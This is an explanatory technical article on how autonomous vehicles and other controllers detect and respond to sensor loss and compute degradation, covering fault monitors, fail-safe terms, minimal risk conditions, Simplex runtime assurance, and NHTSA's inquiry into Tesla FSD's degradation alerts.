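# Operating an Autonomous System After Sensor Loss and Compute Degradation

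## What fails, and how the controller responds

An autonomous system senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Driverless cars, drones, spacecraft and warehouse robots are examples. Each depends on sensors and computers that can break, overheat or give bad results during a job. Switching the machine off often doesn't solve the problem, because a car at speed or an aircraft in flight keeps moving. The controller, the software that turns measurements into commands, then has to work with less information or computing power than its designers planned for. Much of the vocabulary here comes from driverless cars, where nobody sits at the wheel to take over.

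### The control cycle and the state estimate

A controller repeatedly reads the sensors, works out where the machine is and what surrounds it, chooses an action, and sends commands to the brakes, motors or steering. Each repetition is a control cycle, and cycles run at a fixed rate, typically many times a second. A car moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with ten cycles a second travels 1.5 m between decisions. Latency, the time from an event in the world to the machine's physical response, is usually longer than one cycle because the sensor has to register the event, the software has to process it, and the brakes have to engage.

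The controller works from a state estimate, which is a calculated position, speed and picture of the surroundings. It updates this estimate by projecting the last one forward in time and correcting it with new measurements. At design time, engineers set an error bound, which is the largest difference they assume possible between the estimate and the true state. If a sensor degrades in a way nobody foresaw, the actual error can exceed that bound.

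Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, write the situation as two linked equations:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

yₖ = h(xₖ)

Here k counts time steps, x is the true state, u is the command and y is the sensor measurements. Both f and h also depend on the mode, a label such as "everything works" or "front radar failed". A burst tyre changes f, so the same steering command produces a different motion. A sensor fault changes h, so the car moves as before but the measurements relate to its position in a new way. A parked lorry that hides a crossing shrinks the set of safe states without changing f or h. The controller receives only y and has to infer the mode from it. Zheng and colleagues consider the mismatch between the actual mode and the one the controller assumes a fundamental difficulty of the field.

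### How sensing fails

A sensor that stops sending data is the easiest failure to handle, because the gap itself is evidence of a fault. The software can drop that sensor from the estimate and enlarge the error bound. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sorts driving automation into levels, gives an example of the response to a known fault at Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must take over when prompted. When one radar can no longer detect objects reliably, the system prompts the person to take over and meanwhile drives on for several seconds at reduced speed.

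Wrong data that look right are harder to deal with. A camera feed can freeze on its last good frame, and a radar knocked out of line by a kerb strike can place real vehicles in the wrong lane, yet every value stays within its normal range. The software still interprets y using the old h even though h has changed, so the estimate moves away from the truth and may exceed its error bound without triggering an alarm.

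Zheng and colleagues divide the methods for handling such events into two groups. Reactive methods act once the system has observed the new mode or reliably inferred it. Proactive methods plan a continuation for each of several possible modes. The survey finds that engineers handle faults inside the vehicle mostly with reactive methods. These methods don't respond when the system accepts false data as true, so their guarantees can be no more reliable than the fault detection they depend on.

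Bad conditions can degrade a sensor's data even when nothing is broken. Fog shortens a camera's range, and a low sun can wash out its image. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles, distinguishes functional safety from operational safety in its original text. Functional safety concerns hazards from malfunctions, while operational safety concerns hazards that arise without any system fault, such as those from fog, rain, shadows, sunlight or a missed detection. A camera in fog will pass a hardware self-test, and a second camera beside it offers little help because the fog affects both. The term sensor loss therefore covers every case in which a sensor gives no data, or data too poor to use, whether or not it reports a fault.

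### How computing fails

Compute degradation is a loss of processing capacity that makes calculations finish late or not at all. The simplest case is a failed processor. Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst (2023), in *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, note that cars today often contain more than 100 control units and that manufacturers are moving the software onto a few powerful ones. With fewer units, one failure can disable more functions. Weiss and colleagues study a design that restarts safety-critical tasks on surviving hardware and shuts down less critical applications to make room.

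A hot processor throttles itself, lowering its speed to shed heat, so the same calculations take longer. An overloaded processor runs at full speed but has more work than fits into the cycle, for instance when it must track dozens of people at a crowded junction. Overload is worse in one respect, because it tends to happen when the scene is busiest and a prompt answer matters most. In both cases the result arrives late and describes the scene as it was earlier. At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels another 9 m during an extra 0.6 s of delay.

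The effect of losing a radio link depends on what it connected to. If remote computers did part of the calculation, losing the link is like losing a processor. If the link led to human staff, the vehicle may still drive as well as before. Under the Commission's regulation, a remote operator may not drive the vehicle. The operator may request a stop, confirm a proposed manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary and, after an emergency stop, ask it to move at no more than 6 km/h to a better place nearby. A vehicle that loses this link can still stop by itself, but it may have to stay where it stopped.

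Sensing and computing can also fail together because they share a power supply. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that loses its primary electrical power and uses a backup source to end the trip safely.

### A car that cannot stop within its sight

In this invented example, a driverless car that can brake at 4 m/s² is travelling at 15 m/s when it simultaneously loses most of its sensing and much of its computing. "Sight" here means the distance over which its sensors reliably detect an obstacle.

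| | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 80 m | 25 m |
| Latency | 0.3 s | 0.9 s |
| Position error bound | 0.2 m | 1.0 m |
| Stopping distance from 15 m/s | 32.6 m | 41.6 m |

The last row follows from a formula with two parts. During the latency the car has not yet begun to brake, so it covers its speed times the latency, vτ. Braking from speed v at a constant rate a then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which comes to v²/2a. The stopping distance is the sum:

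d = vτ + v²/2a

Before the loss, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 15 × 0.3 + 225/8 = 4.5 + 28.1 = 32.6 m to stop, well within its 80 m sensor range. Afterwards it needs 13.5 + 28.1 = 41.6 m, but its sensor range is only 25 m. If a stationary obstacle appears at that range, the car travels 13.5 m before the brakes act, brakes over the remaining 11.5 m, and hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s.

In this case, the shorter sight distance is more serious than the slower computing. Braking takes 28.1 m even with no latency, so the shorter sight alone would have been intolerable. With 80 m of sight, the car could have tolerated the slower computing. The larger error bound matters mainly for the car's position across the lane. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so with a possible error of 1.0 m it may be over the line while the state estimate places it in the middle.

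### Fail-safe, fail-degraded, fail-operational

Engineers have a family of terms for what a system does after a fault. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that work on automated driving used these terms widely, but mostly without definitions and sometimes ambiguously. They proposed a consistent set, which Ackermann (2023) adopts and explains in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*.

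The set is based on whether the system stays in a safe state, meaning one that poses no unreasonable risk, and whether it still provides its specified function. A number called operability is 1 if both hold, 0 if the system is safe but no longer provides that function, and −1 if it is not safe. Comparing performance with that of a fault-free system separates the two cases that score 1.

| Term | Safe state | Function | Operability | The example car |
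|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Kept | Provided at full performance | 1 | Spare equipment restores sight and latency; the car drives on at 15 m/s |
| Fail-degraded | Kept | Provided below full performance | 1 | The car continues its trip at a speed that suits 25 m of sight |
| Fail-safe | Kept | Given up | 0 | The car abandons the trip and comes to rest in a well-defined condition |
| Fail-unsafe | Lost | Irrelevant | −1 | The car carries on at 15 m/s |

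Each term applies to one combination of faults, not to a system as a whole. Ten faults allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, including the one with no fault. A car may be fail-operational with one camera out but fail-unsafe if a radar is out too, so a claim that a vehicle "is fail-operational" is incomplete unless it specifies the faults.

The label also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Weiss and colleagues call a system fail-operational when it keeps its critical applications running by sacrificing others. Under the scheme of Stolte and colleagues, that label fits if the system includes only the critical applications, but the same behaviour is fail-degraded if the system includes everything the car was supposed to do.

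These definitions depend heavily on the term "unreasonable risk", which nobody has defined numerically. Ackermann reports that there is no established framework for measuring it. The European Commission instead counts a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

### The minimal risk condition

When a road vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, the usual fail-safe outcome is a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. The vehicle reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which can range from braking in lane to leaving the road altogether. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives two examples that start with sensor faults. A car with a minor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard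 lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, might stop immediately. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but later versions require only a reduced risk.

SAE International's definition is similar and equally flexible. At Level 4, where the vehicle must reach the condition without human help, the result depends on the type and extent of the failure and on the circumstances. Either stopping in the current path of travel or driving back to a depot can qualify.

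A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society criticizes this latitude using a case close to the example car's. A deer strike destroys critical sensors, and the car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in a live lane may be the best it can do, and J3016 counts that stop as a minimal risk condition. The commentary proposes distinguishing the "attainable" condition, which this driving system can reach in its present state, from the "expected" condition, which a working driving system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road. A broken driveshaft would excuse the stop in lane, because no driving system could have done better, but lost sensors would not, because a working system could have reached the shoulder.

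The proposal's argument is that the current wording makes Level 4 circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can reach under the circumstances, every system that manages to stop has reached it, and Level 3 no longer exists as a separate category. The logic seems right, but the author concedes a difficulty. Someone has to draw a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is unclear on which side a brake actuator falls. J3016 already draws such a line for the extreme case in which a failure incapacitates the driving system entirely. A separate vehicle function may then bring the car to a controlled stop in its path, which SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, not a fallback. Under both readings, the example car should stop in its lane if it cannot check the shoulder, but they differ on whether its developer may count that stop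 as a success.

Sources also disagree about whether the condition is safe. Ackermann holds that it is not inherently a safe state, since a stationary car in fast traffic may still pose an unacceptable risk. The Commission's regulation treats the condition and a safe state as equivalent, and so does a footnote in Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), in which the robotaxi company describes its own practice. Ackermann's position is more careful, because other vehicles are still moving after the car stops.

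Newer rules have not settled how or where a driverless vehicle should stop. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Member countries have six months from 30 July to object, and more than a fifth must do so to block it, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The drafters use the term "mitigated" risk condition. Proposed guidance calls for a full stop with the parking brake on but does not prescribe the route or the place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. In April, SAE pointed out that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe location or define "unsafe location", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

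### Runtime assurance and the other responses

Many designs that carry out such a response share a structure called runtime assurance. It combines a capable main controller that nobody has fully verified, a monitor that checks whether the sensors, computers and main controller are working within limits, and a simpler, verified fallback controller that takes over when any of them is not. Weiss and colleagues describe an established form, the simplex architecture, which has a high-performance subsystem for normal work and a safety controller for faults. Zheng and colleagues write the general idea as a formula for a supervisor that receives the state, the mode and the main controller's command, and passes the command on or alters it. The formula uses the true state x, but a car with damaged sensors has only an estimate of x, so a check that ignores the estimate's error bound can approve an unsafe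 command.

The example car's monitor must first detect that sight, latency or position error has gone outside its limits, even if no component reports a fault. The fallback controller must then take over while it can still keep the car safe, and the main controller should regain control only when there are good grounds to trust it again. While the fallback controller is in charge, the car uses only pre-verified patterns, which are action sequences that engineers have shown in advance to be safe whenever their stated conditions hold. The patterns it may use depend on the conditions that the remaining sensors can still confirm. Stopping is not always the right choice, since a car on a railway crossing is safer if it moves on.

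Meanwhile, the surviving processors drop less important work so that the braking and steering calculations finish on time. The car enters a degraded mode, which has tighter rules than normal operation, and increases its safety margins (the distance, time or speed it holds in reserve) until it can again stop within the distance it can see. Any software that learns from experience stops learning, because damaged sensors give it bad data. Uncertainty flags in the incident record mark values as estimated, stale, doubtful or missing, so that investigators do not mistake an estimate for a measurement.

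## How the system detects that it is impaired

No response can start until the monitor detects the loss. For every 0.1 s of delay, the hypothetical car travels 1.5 m of its remaining 25 m sensor range. Designers combine several checks because each misses some faults. The least demanding checks test whether a component is running at all, and more demanding ones test whether its data are plausible.

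### Heartbeats, watchdogs and deadlines

Sensors and computers can send the monitor a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. The monitor treats a component as lost only after several messages in a row fail to arrive, because data networks occasionally drop messages. If a lidar reports every 0.1 s and the monitor waits for three missed messages, the alarm comes about 0.3 s after the last message, by which time a car moving at 15 m/s has travelled 4.5 m.

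A watchdog timer detects when a program hangs. It counts down towards zero, usually in separate hardware, and working software resets it every cycle. If the program hangs, the timer reaches zero and the hardware restarts the computer or alerts the monitor.

Both checks use few computing resources, but they show only that the process sending the signal is still running. A camera can freeze on an old frame while another process goes on sending heartbeats. Attaching a counter and a time stamp to each frame helps, because a frozen camera then repeats an old number. Identical images also suggest a freeze, because electronic noise makes two real frames differ slightly even when nothing in the scene moves.

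A throttled or overloaded processor often keeps sending its heartbeat, so the monitor counts missed deadlines. Because a busy processor will occasionally finish late, a rule might allow two late results in any ten cycles and raise the alarm at the third. This count can miss a growing queue, in which every step finishes on time but works on older and older data. The monitor can detect the queue by calculating the time between a sensor measurement and the resulting brake command. In the example car, that delay would account for most of the rise in latency from 0.3 s to 0.9 s. The monitor also needs processing time of its own, because it may run late if it shares an overloaded processor.

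### Comparing sensors with each other

If a radar puts the vehicle ahead at 40 m and a lidar puts it at 46 m, at least one of them is wrong. Whether a difference is suspicious depends on how large the sensors' errors normally are. If those errors are independent, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). For sensors with standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.4 m, that is 0.5 m, so a difference of half a metre is ordinary, but one of 6 m is twelve standard deviations and therefore suspicious.

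Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor has it. A third sensor lets the system identify the faulty one by majority vote, provided that only one is wrong. The vote fails when a single cause, such as fog in front of every camera, affects several sensors, a problem engineers call common-mode failure. It can also occur in software. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, lists common-mode failure as a risk when the component that proposes an action and the one that scores it share training data.

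A camera and a radar share fewer weaknesses than two cameras do, because fog that blocks light has little effect on radar waves. But dissimilar sensors also disagree when both are working. A radar may receive a strong echo from a metal sign above the road, which the camera correctly places outside the vehicle's path. Adding a radar therefore provides a check on the cameras but also a new source of false alarms.

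### Comparing a reading with its prediction

The monitor can also compare a sensor's reading with the system's own prediction. The prediction usually comes from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the system's state and uses that estimate to predict what each sensor should report. The difference between the reading and the prediction, called the residual, should look like random noise around zero. If it is too large for noise to explain, either the sensor has a fault or the vehicle is no longer moving as the model predicts.

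Suppose a satellite positioning reading lies 1.2 m ahead of the predicted position and 0.4 m to the side, and that the residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.3 m in each direction. The monitor divides each part by the standard deviation, squares the results and adds them:

d² = (1.2/0.3)² + (0.4/0.3)² = 16 + 1.8 = 17.8

If nothing is wrong and the errors follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each direction. The chance that d² exceeds a threshold t is then e^(−t/2), so d² is below 9.21 for 99% of healthy readings. A healthy sensor would produce a value as high as 17.8 only about once in 7,000 readings, so the monitor counts this reading as a failure. The general form is d² = rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and S is the matrix of their expected variances and correlations.

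The 0.3 m standard deviation has to include the uncertainty of the prediction as well as the sensor's noise. After other sensors fail, the prediction becomes less certain, which weakens the test. With a standard deviation of 0.6 m, the same disagreement gives a d² of 4.4 and passes.

Small persistent errors are harder to catch. A constant offset of 0.6 m, with the standard deviation back at 0.3 m, produces an average d² of 6 (2 from ordinary noise and 4 from the offset), which is below the threshold for a single reading. The monitor can add up d² over several readings. Over ten readings the total averages 60, well above the 99% threshold of 37.6 for a sum of that length, but collecting them takes a full second. This also fails if the error grows slowly enough, because the filter shifts its estimate a little towards the faulty sensor in each cycle and the residual never becomes large.

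### False alarms against delay

A 99% threshold rejects 1% of healthy readings. At ten readings a second, that means one false alarm every 10 s, too often for any car to hand over to its fallback. A common remedy is to require several failures in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of three consecutive failures is 0.01³, or one in a million, which gives one false alarm in about 28 hours. However, waiting for three failures means the alarm may come as late as 0.3 s after the fault begins.

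The 28-hour figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Consecutive errors often share a cause, as when a tall building reflects satellite signals for several seconds. Suppose 1% of healthy readings still fail overall, but after one failure the next reading has a 50% chance of failing too. A new run of failures then begins in 0.5% of readings, and a quarter of those runs reach three failures, so a false alarm occurs about every 80 s.

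| Failures required in a row | Time between false alarms, independent errors | Time between false alarms, errors in runs | Delay for a clear fault | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 20 s | up to 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 17 min | 40 s | up to 0.2 s | 3.0 m |
| 3 | 28 h | 80 s | up to 0.3 s | 4.5 m |

The delays in the table apply to a fault so large that every reading fails the test. If a fault makes only half the readings fail, three failures in a row take 14 readings on average, which is 1.4 s, or 21 m of travel.

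Alternatively, the monitor could act on a single reading above a higher threshold of 27.6. Under normal noise, this has the same one-in-a-million chance, and the monitor needn't wait for two more readings. But it would miss any disagreement smaller than about 1.6 m, including the one worked through above, whereas a threshold of 9.21 catches anything beyond 0.9 m. The higher threshold also relies on the normal distribution to predict one-in-a-million errors, and real sensors tend to produce outliers more often than that. Recorded drives are a better basis for these settings than the formula, because they contain the runs and outliers that the formula leaves out.

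### Which faults matter, and how early

A large residual shows that something is off without showing whether it is dangerous. Ballotta, Peruffo and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection via output-based barrier functions*, object that detectors of this type raise alarms for harmless faults and don't by themselves guarantee detection in time. Their alternative reduces the sensor readings y to a single number, g(y), which is zero or negative inside a region they have shown to be safe. In a fault-free system, g can rise towards zero only at a limited rate:

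g(yₖ₊₁) − g(yₖ) ≤ α(−g(yₖ)) − β

The function α reduces the permitted rise as g approaches zero, and β tightens the limit to allow for noise. The monitor raises an alarm when g rises by more than this limit. Ballotta and colleagues compute an inner region from which no fault up to an assumed maximum size can carry the system into danger within p time steps. If the monitor detects a fault while the system is inside that region, the system has at least p steps left to act. For a car that runs ten cycles a second and has a fallback that needs 0.9 s to take effect, p would be 9.

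This is a useful way to pose the problem because it ties detection to the time the response needs. The guarantee is limited, though, because the inner region is empty if the possible faults are severe enough. It also applies only when faults enter the equation of motion, f, and the measurement equation, h, contains only bounded noise. This covers a burst tyre, but not a frozen camera unless its error stays within the noise bound. The tests were numerical, on two small systems and a standard model of three connected water tanks.

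### Estimating how far the sensors reach

The checks so far can all pass even when the distance a car can see drops from 80 m to 25 m, so the system also has to estimate its own visual range. One method uses objects whose positions are already on the map. If the cameras normally detect road signs at 80 m and now detect every sign only at 25 m, the range has fallen to about 25 m. Other methods measure how quickly image contrast fades with distance, or what share of laser pulses return an echo. A developer can also train a classifier on images of fog, glare and dust, and have the system raise an alert when the classifier's score passes a threshold.

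A sensor may detect nothing because it is blind or because the road is empty. A cautious designer therefore counts a stretch of road as visible only when there is positive evidence, such as a clear view of the road surface. This rule makes the car slow down more often, sometimes unnecessarily, so the designer faces pressure to relax it.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining whether a self-check of this kind failed on public roads in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies entirely on cameras. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it at all times, so its degradation detection system exists mainly to warn the driver. Tesla introduced the detection system when it began moving away from radar in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility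 Conditions* (2026), which opened the current stage of the inquiry.

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that on 18 March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. One of the nine crashes was fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system did not detect the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

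Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Its own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and the update would apparently have made no difference in the other six.

These cases are evidence that late warnings happened, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Investigators chose them because they ended in crashes, and the published summaries don't give the number of times the system warned drivers correctly or raised a false alarm. The true count may also be higher than nine, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting, and the agency is analysing six more incidents.

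NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla for many of the missing figures. Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and then how long it takes to alert the driver and to disengage. NHTSA also requests detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, the confidence threshold for each alert, and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It asks about the changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking, including any effect on the system's ability to detect real cases. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

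The agency also wants the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) guesses from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards that cameras miss, but the writer admits not knowing what the document contains.

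Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made the company's most direct case for using cameras alone in messages that Electrek published. He wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise", though he conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone if it existed. Electrek replies that such radar is now common. Musk's point about noise is reasonable, since a poor second sensor does add false alarms, but it concerns overall accuracy. A radar that makes the estimate slightly worse in clear weather could still be the only sensor able to reveal that glare has blinded the cameras. Tesla has also said publicly that a newer way of reading its cameras, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of vision from glare, and NHTSA has asked for the test results.

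Tesla's other defence is that the driver is responsible. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, an article about a separate inquiry into traffic violations, reports that Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene. NHTSA's July letter responds that the drivers in these nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. A driver can see fog but cannot directly tell when low sun has washed out a camera image, so the defence partly depends on the warning under investigation.

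Nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA granted extra time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the inquiry as an engineering analysis and reported no recall or closure.

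### When some of the monitor's inputs are wrong

A monitor that compares sensors needs enough accurate readings to expose the bad ones. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a single-author preprint, works out how many are enough in a simplified linear model of a mobile phone network, where an attacker can set some of the readings to any value. The paper's numbers don't carry over to cars, but its central condition is useful for thinking about any monitor.

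Let q be the number of inputs that may be corrupted. The monitor can keep the system safe without interrupting normal operation early only if the inputs still determine the system's state after any 2q of them are removed. Control engineers call a system "observable" when its state can be worked out from readings taken over a period and a model of how the system moves. A position sensor makes a car's position observable, but a speed sensor alone doesn't, because the car could have started anywhere.

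The number doubles because the bad inputs are unknown. Suppose one of a car's two position sensors puts it 1 m from the edge of the road and the other puts it 3 m away. Either could be faulty, and no computation on the two readings can determine which. Here q is 1, and removing two sensors leaves none, so the condition fails. Adding a third sensor satisfies the condition, which generalizes the majority vote.

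Fog that blinds four cameras counts as four corrupted inputs, and few cars have enough sensors to meet the condition for that many. Al-Eryani shows two ways to relax the requirement. First, if the designer knows in advance which inputs could be corrupted, the others may be enough on their own, even if every suspect input is wrong at once. In the simulated network, having three trusted counters raised the number of tolerable corrupted inputs from two to six. In a car, radar and lidar might serve as the trusted inputs when cameras fail, if they could establish the relevant state on their own. Second, the monitor only needs enough of the state to tell which side of the safety limit the system is on. In the simulation, this raised the tolerable number from one to two or three for some definitions of the limit and made no difference for others.

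The condition is always necessary for safety, but it is sufficient only if the readings contain no random noise. The noise in the model has no upper limit, so different states can produce the same readings by chance, and no finite set of readings can rule out every wrong state with certainty. Al-Eryani's remedy is a monitor that keeps every state consistent with the readings and hands control to the fallback when the worst of them passes the trigger limit. This works as long as the true state is among those kept, so the chance of losing safety depends on how often the consistency test wrongly rejects the true state. The chi-square test makes the same kind of error when it rejects 1% of healthy readings. The proof also assumes that the fallback takes over without delay.

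In a noise-free simulation with a safe limit of 1, this worst-case monitor handed over at step 13 and the load peaked at 0.58. A monitor that settled on one consistent but false estimate never handed over, and the system left its safe range at step 16.

Better sensing doesn't stop someone from triggering the fallback on purpose. The monitor is supposed to hand over to the fallback when the system nears its limit, so anyone who can push the system there can choose when the handover happens. They don't need to falsify any data, because if the dangerous condition is real, the readings are true and pass every authenticity check. Al-Eryani describes this as trading availability for safety. That trade is harder to accept for a car than for a phone network, because a car's fallback may leave it stopped in traffic. A looser trigger limit would make the fallback harder to provoke but leave it less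 margin to work, so the fallback has to be acceptable anywhere someone might provoke it.

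## Handing control to the fallback and taking it back

Once a moving car's monitor detects a loss, it may have only about a second to hand control to the fallback controller. Returning control to the main controller is less urgent but also risky, because resuming too early can recreate the danger.

### How the Simplex architecture switches

The standard design for the handover is the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented it as a way to introduce new control software safely while a machine is running. They demonstrated it on equipment that deposits thin films during chip-making. A typical version repeats these steps in every control cycle:

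1. The sensors send their data to both the main controller and the fallback controller.
2. Each controller calculates its own command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the main controller's command would produce one cycle later.
4. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the monitor passes on the main controller's command. Otherwise it sends the fallback's command.

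The fallback calculates a command even when the monitor doesn't use it, so it can take over within one cycle. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback both run in every cycle. If an overloaded processor skips them for a few cycles, the car loses this protection when it is most likely to need it.

The fallback can be very simple. Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The switching rule is harder to design, because it protects only against the dangers it covers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes tests in which a simulated car received faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or crossing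 a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only local driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in 44% of those runs, the same share as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the share to 73%. The Simplex monitor's failure to detect any faults is unsurprising, because Tsai and Hariri chose faults its rule didn't cover, but designers can leave similar gaps by accident.

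### The recoverable set

Step 4 depends on the recoverable set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a set of safe states that the system never leaves if the fallback controller takes over while the system is in the set.

The recoverable set is smaller than the set of safe states, because a moving machine can't stop at once. If the example car is 20 m from a wall at 15 m/s, it hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time because braking alone takes 28.1 m. With a fallback that brakes in lane, the car is in the recoverable set only if its distance from the obstacle is at least its stopping distance. Before the loss, that stopping distance is 32.6 m.

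The monitor has to switch before the car is that close, because it acts only once per cycle and its state estimate contains an error. Designers commonly shrink the set by the largest change in state possible in one cycle, here 1.5 m. Adding the 0.2 m error bound puts the switching point at 34.3 m.

A fault can shrink the recoverable set instantly. Suppose the car is 38 m from a stationary lorry when it loses its sight and computing power. Its stopping distance jumps from 32.6 m to 41.6 m, which puts it outside the recoverable set although its position and speed haven't changed. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with switching between modes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that physical failures change how the system moves, so a Simplex design for the intact system may not work for the damaged one. If a brake fault halved the example car's deceleration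 to 2 m/s², its braking distance would double to 56.3 m. The monitor therefore needs a recoverable set for each fault it is meant to handle.

Calculating these sets is hard. For a simple linear system, the set can be an ellipsoid of states x for which xᵀPx < 1, where the matrix P comes from the fallback's design. The monitor can then check a state with only a few multiplications. For more complicated systems, Zheng and colleagues report that exact calculation becomes impractical at about five variables unless engineers simplify the problem. A car's position on the road (two variables), speed, heading and steering angle already make five. Engineers therefore use approximations that are deliberately too small, which is safe but makes the fallback take over more often than necessary.

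*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the fallback is safe. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. But these checks need computing power, which compute degradation reduces. When a check doesn't finish in time, designs of this type use a stored sequence of commands already known to be safe, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

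*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lets the main controller drive as aggressively as possible, provided that a certified recovery remains possible. The method calculates a "tube" of states around the fallback's planned path. If the switch happens inside the tube, the car's distance from that path shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt), where t is the time since the switch. For example, with a rate γ of 1 per second, at most 37% of the distance would remain after one second and 14% after two. The software predicts when the car will leave the tube and schedules the switch before then.

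Berrueta and colleagues tested this on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, and it repeatedly recovered the car from a racing line at the limits of its handling. That is better evidence than a simulation, but the danger came from aggressive driving rather than lost sensors.

### The switching deadline

Suppose that before the loss, the example car's sensors had located a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead. The car can now see only 25 m, so it relies on the remembered position. It needs 41.6 m to stop, including the 0.9 s that the slowed computers need before the brakes act. The remaining distance gives the deadline for the handover:

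t = (60 − 41.6)/15 = 1.2 s

The monitor has to detect the loss, decide to switch and complete the switch before the deadline. The 1 m position error bound shortens this deadline from 1.23 s to 1.16 s.

If the monitor waits for three failed readings in a row, it takes 0.3 s to detect a clear fault and an average of 1.4 s to detect an intermittent one that spoils half the readings. If deciding takes another 0.1 s and switching 0.2 s, the totals are 0.6 s and 1.7 s. The table also includes a fallback that runs on its own undamaged computer and keeps the original latency of 0.3 s. All values in this example are invented.

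| Fault | Fallback's latency | Detection, decision and switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 s | 0.6 s | Stops 9.4 m short |
| Intermittent | 0.9 s | 1.7 s | Hits the obstacle at 7.5 m/s |
| Clear | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | Stops 18.4 m short |
| Intermittent | 0.3 s | 1.7 s | Stops 1.9 m short |

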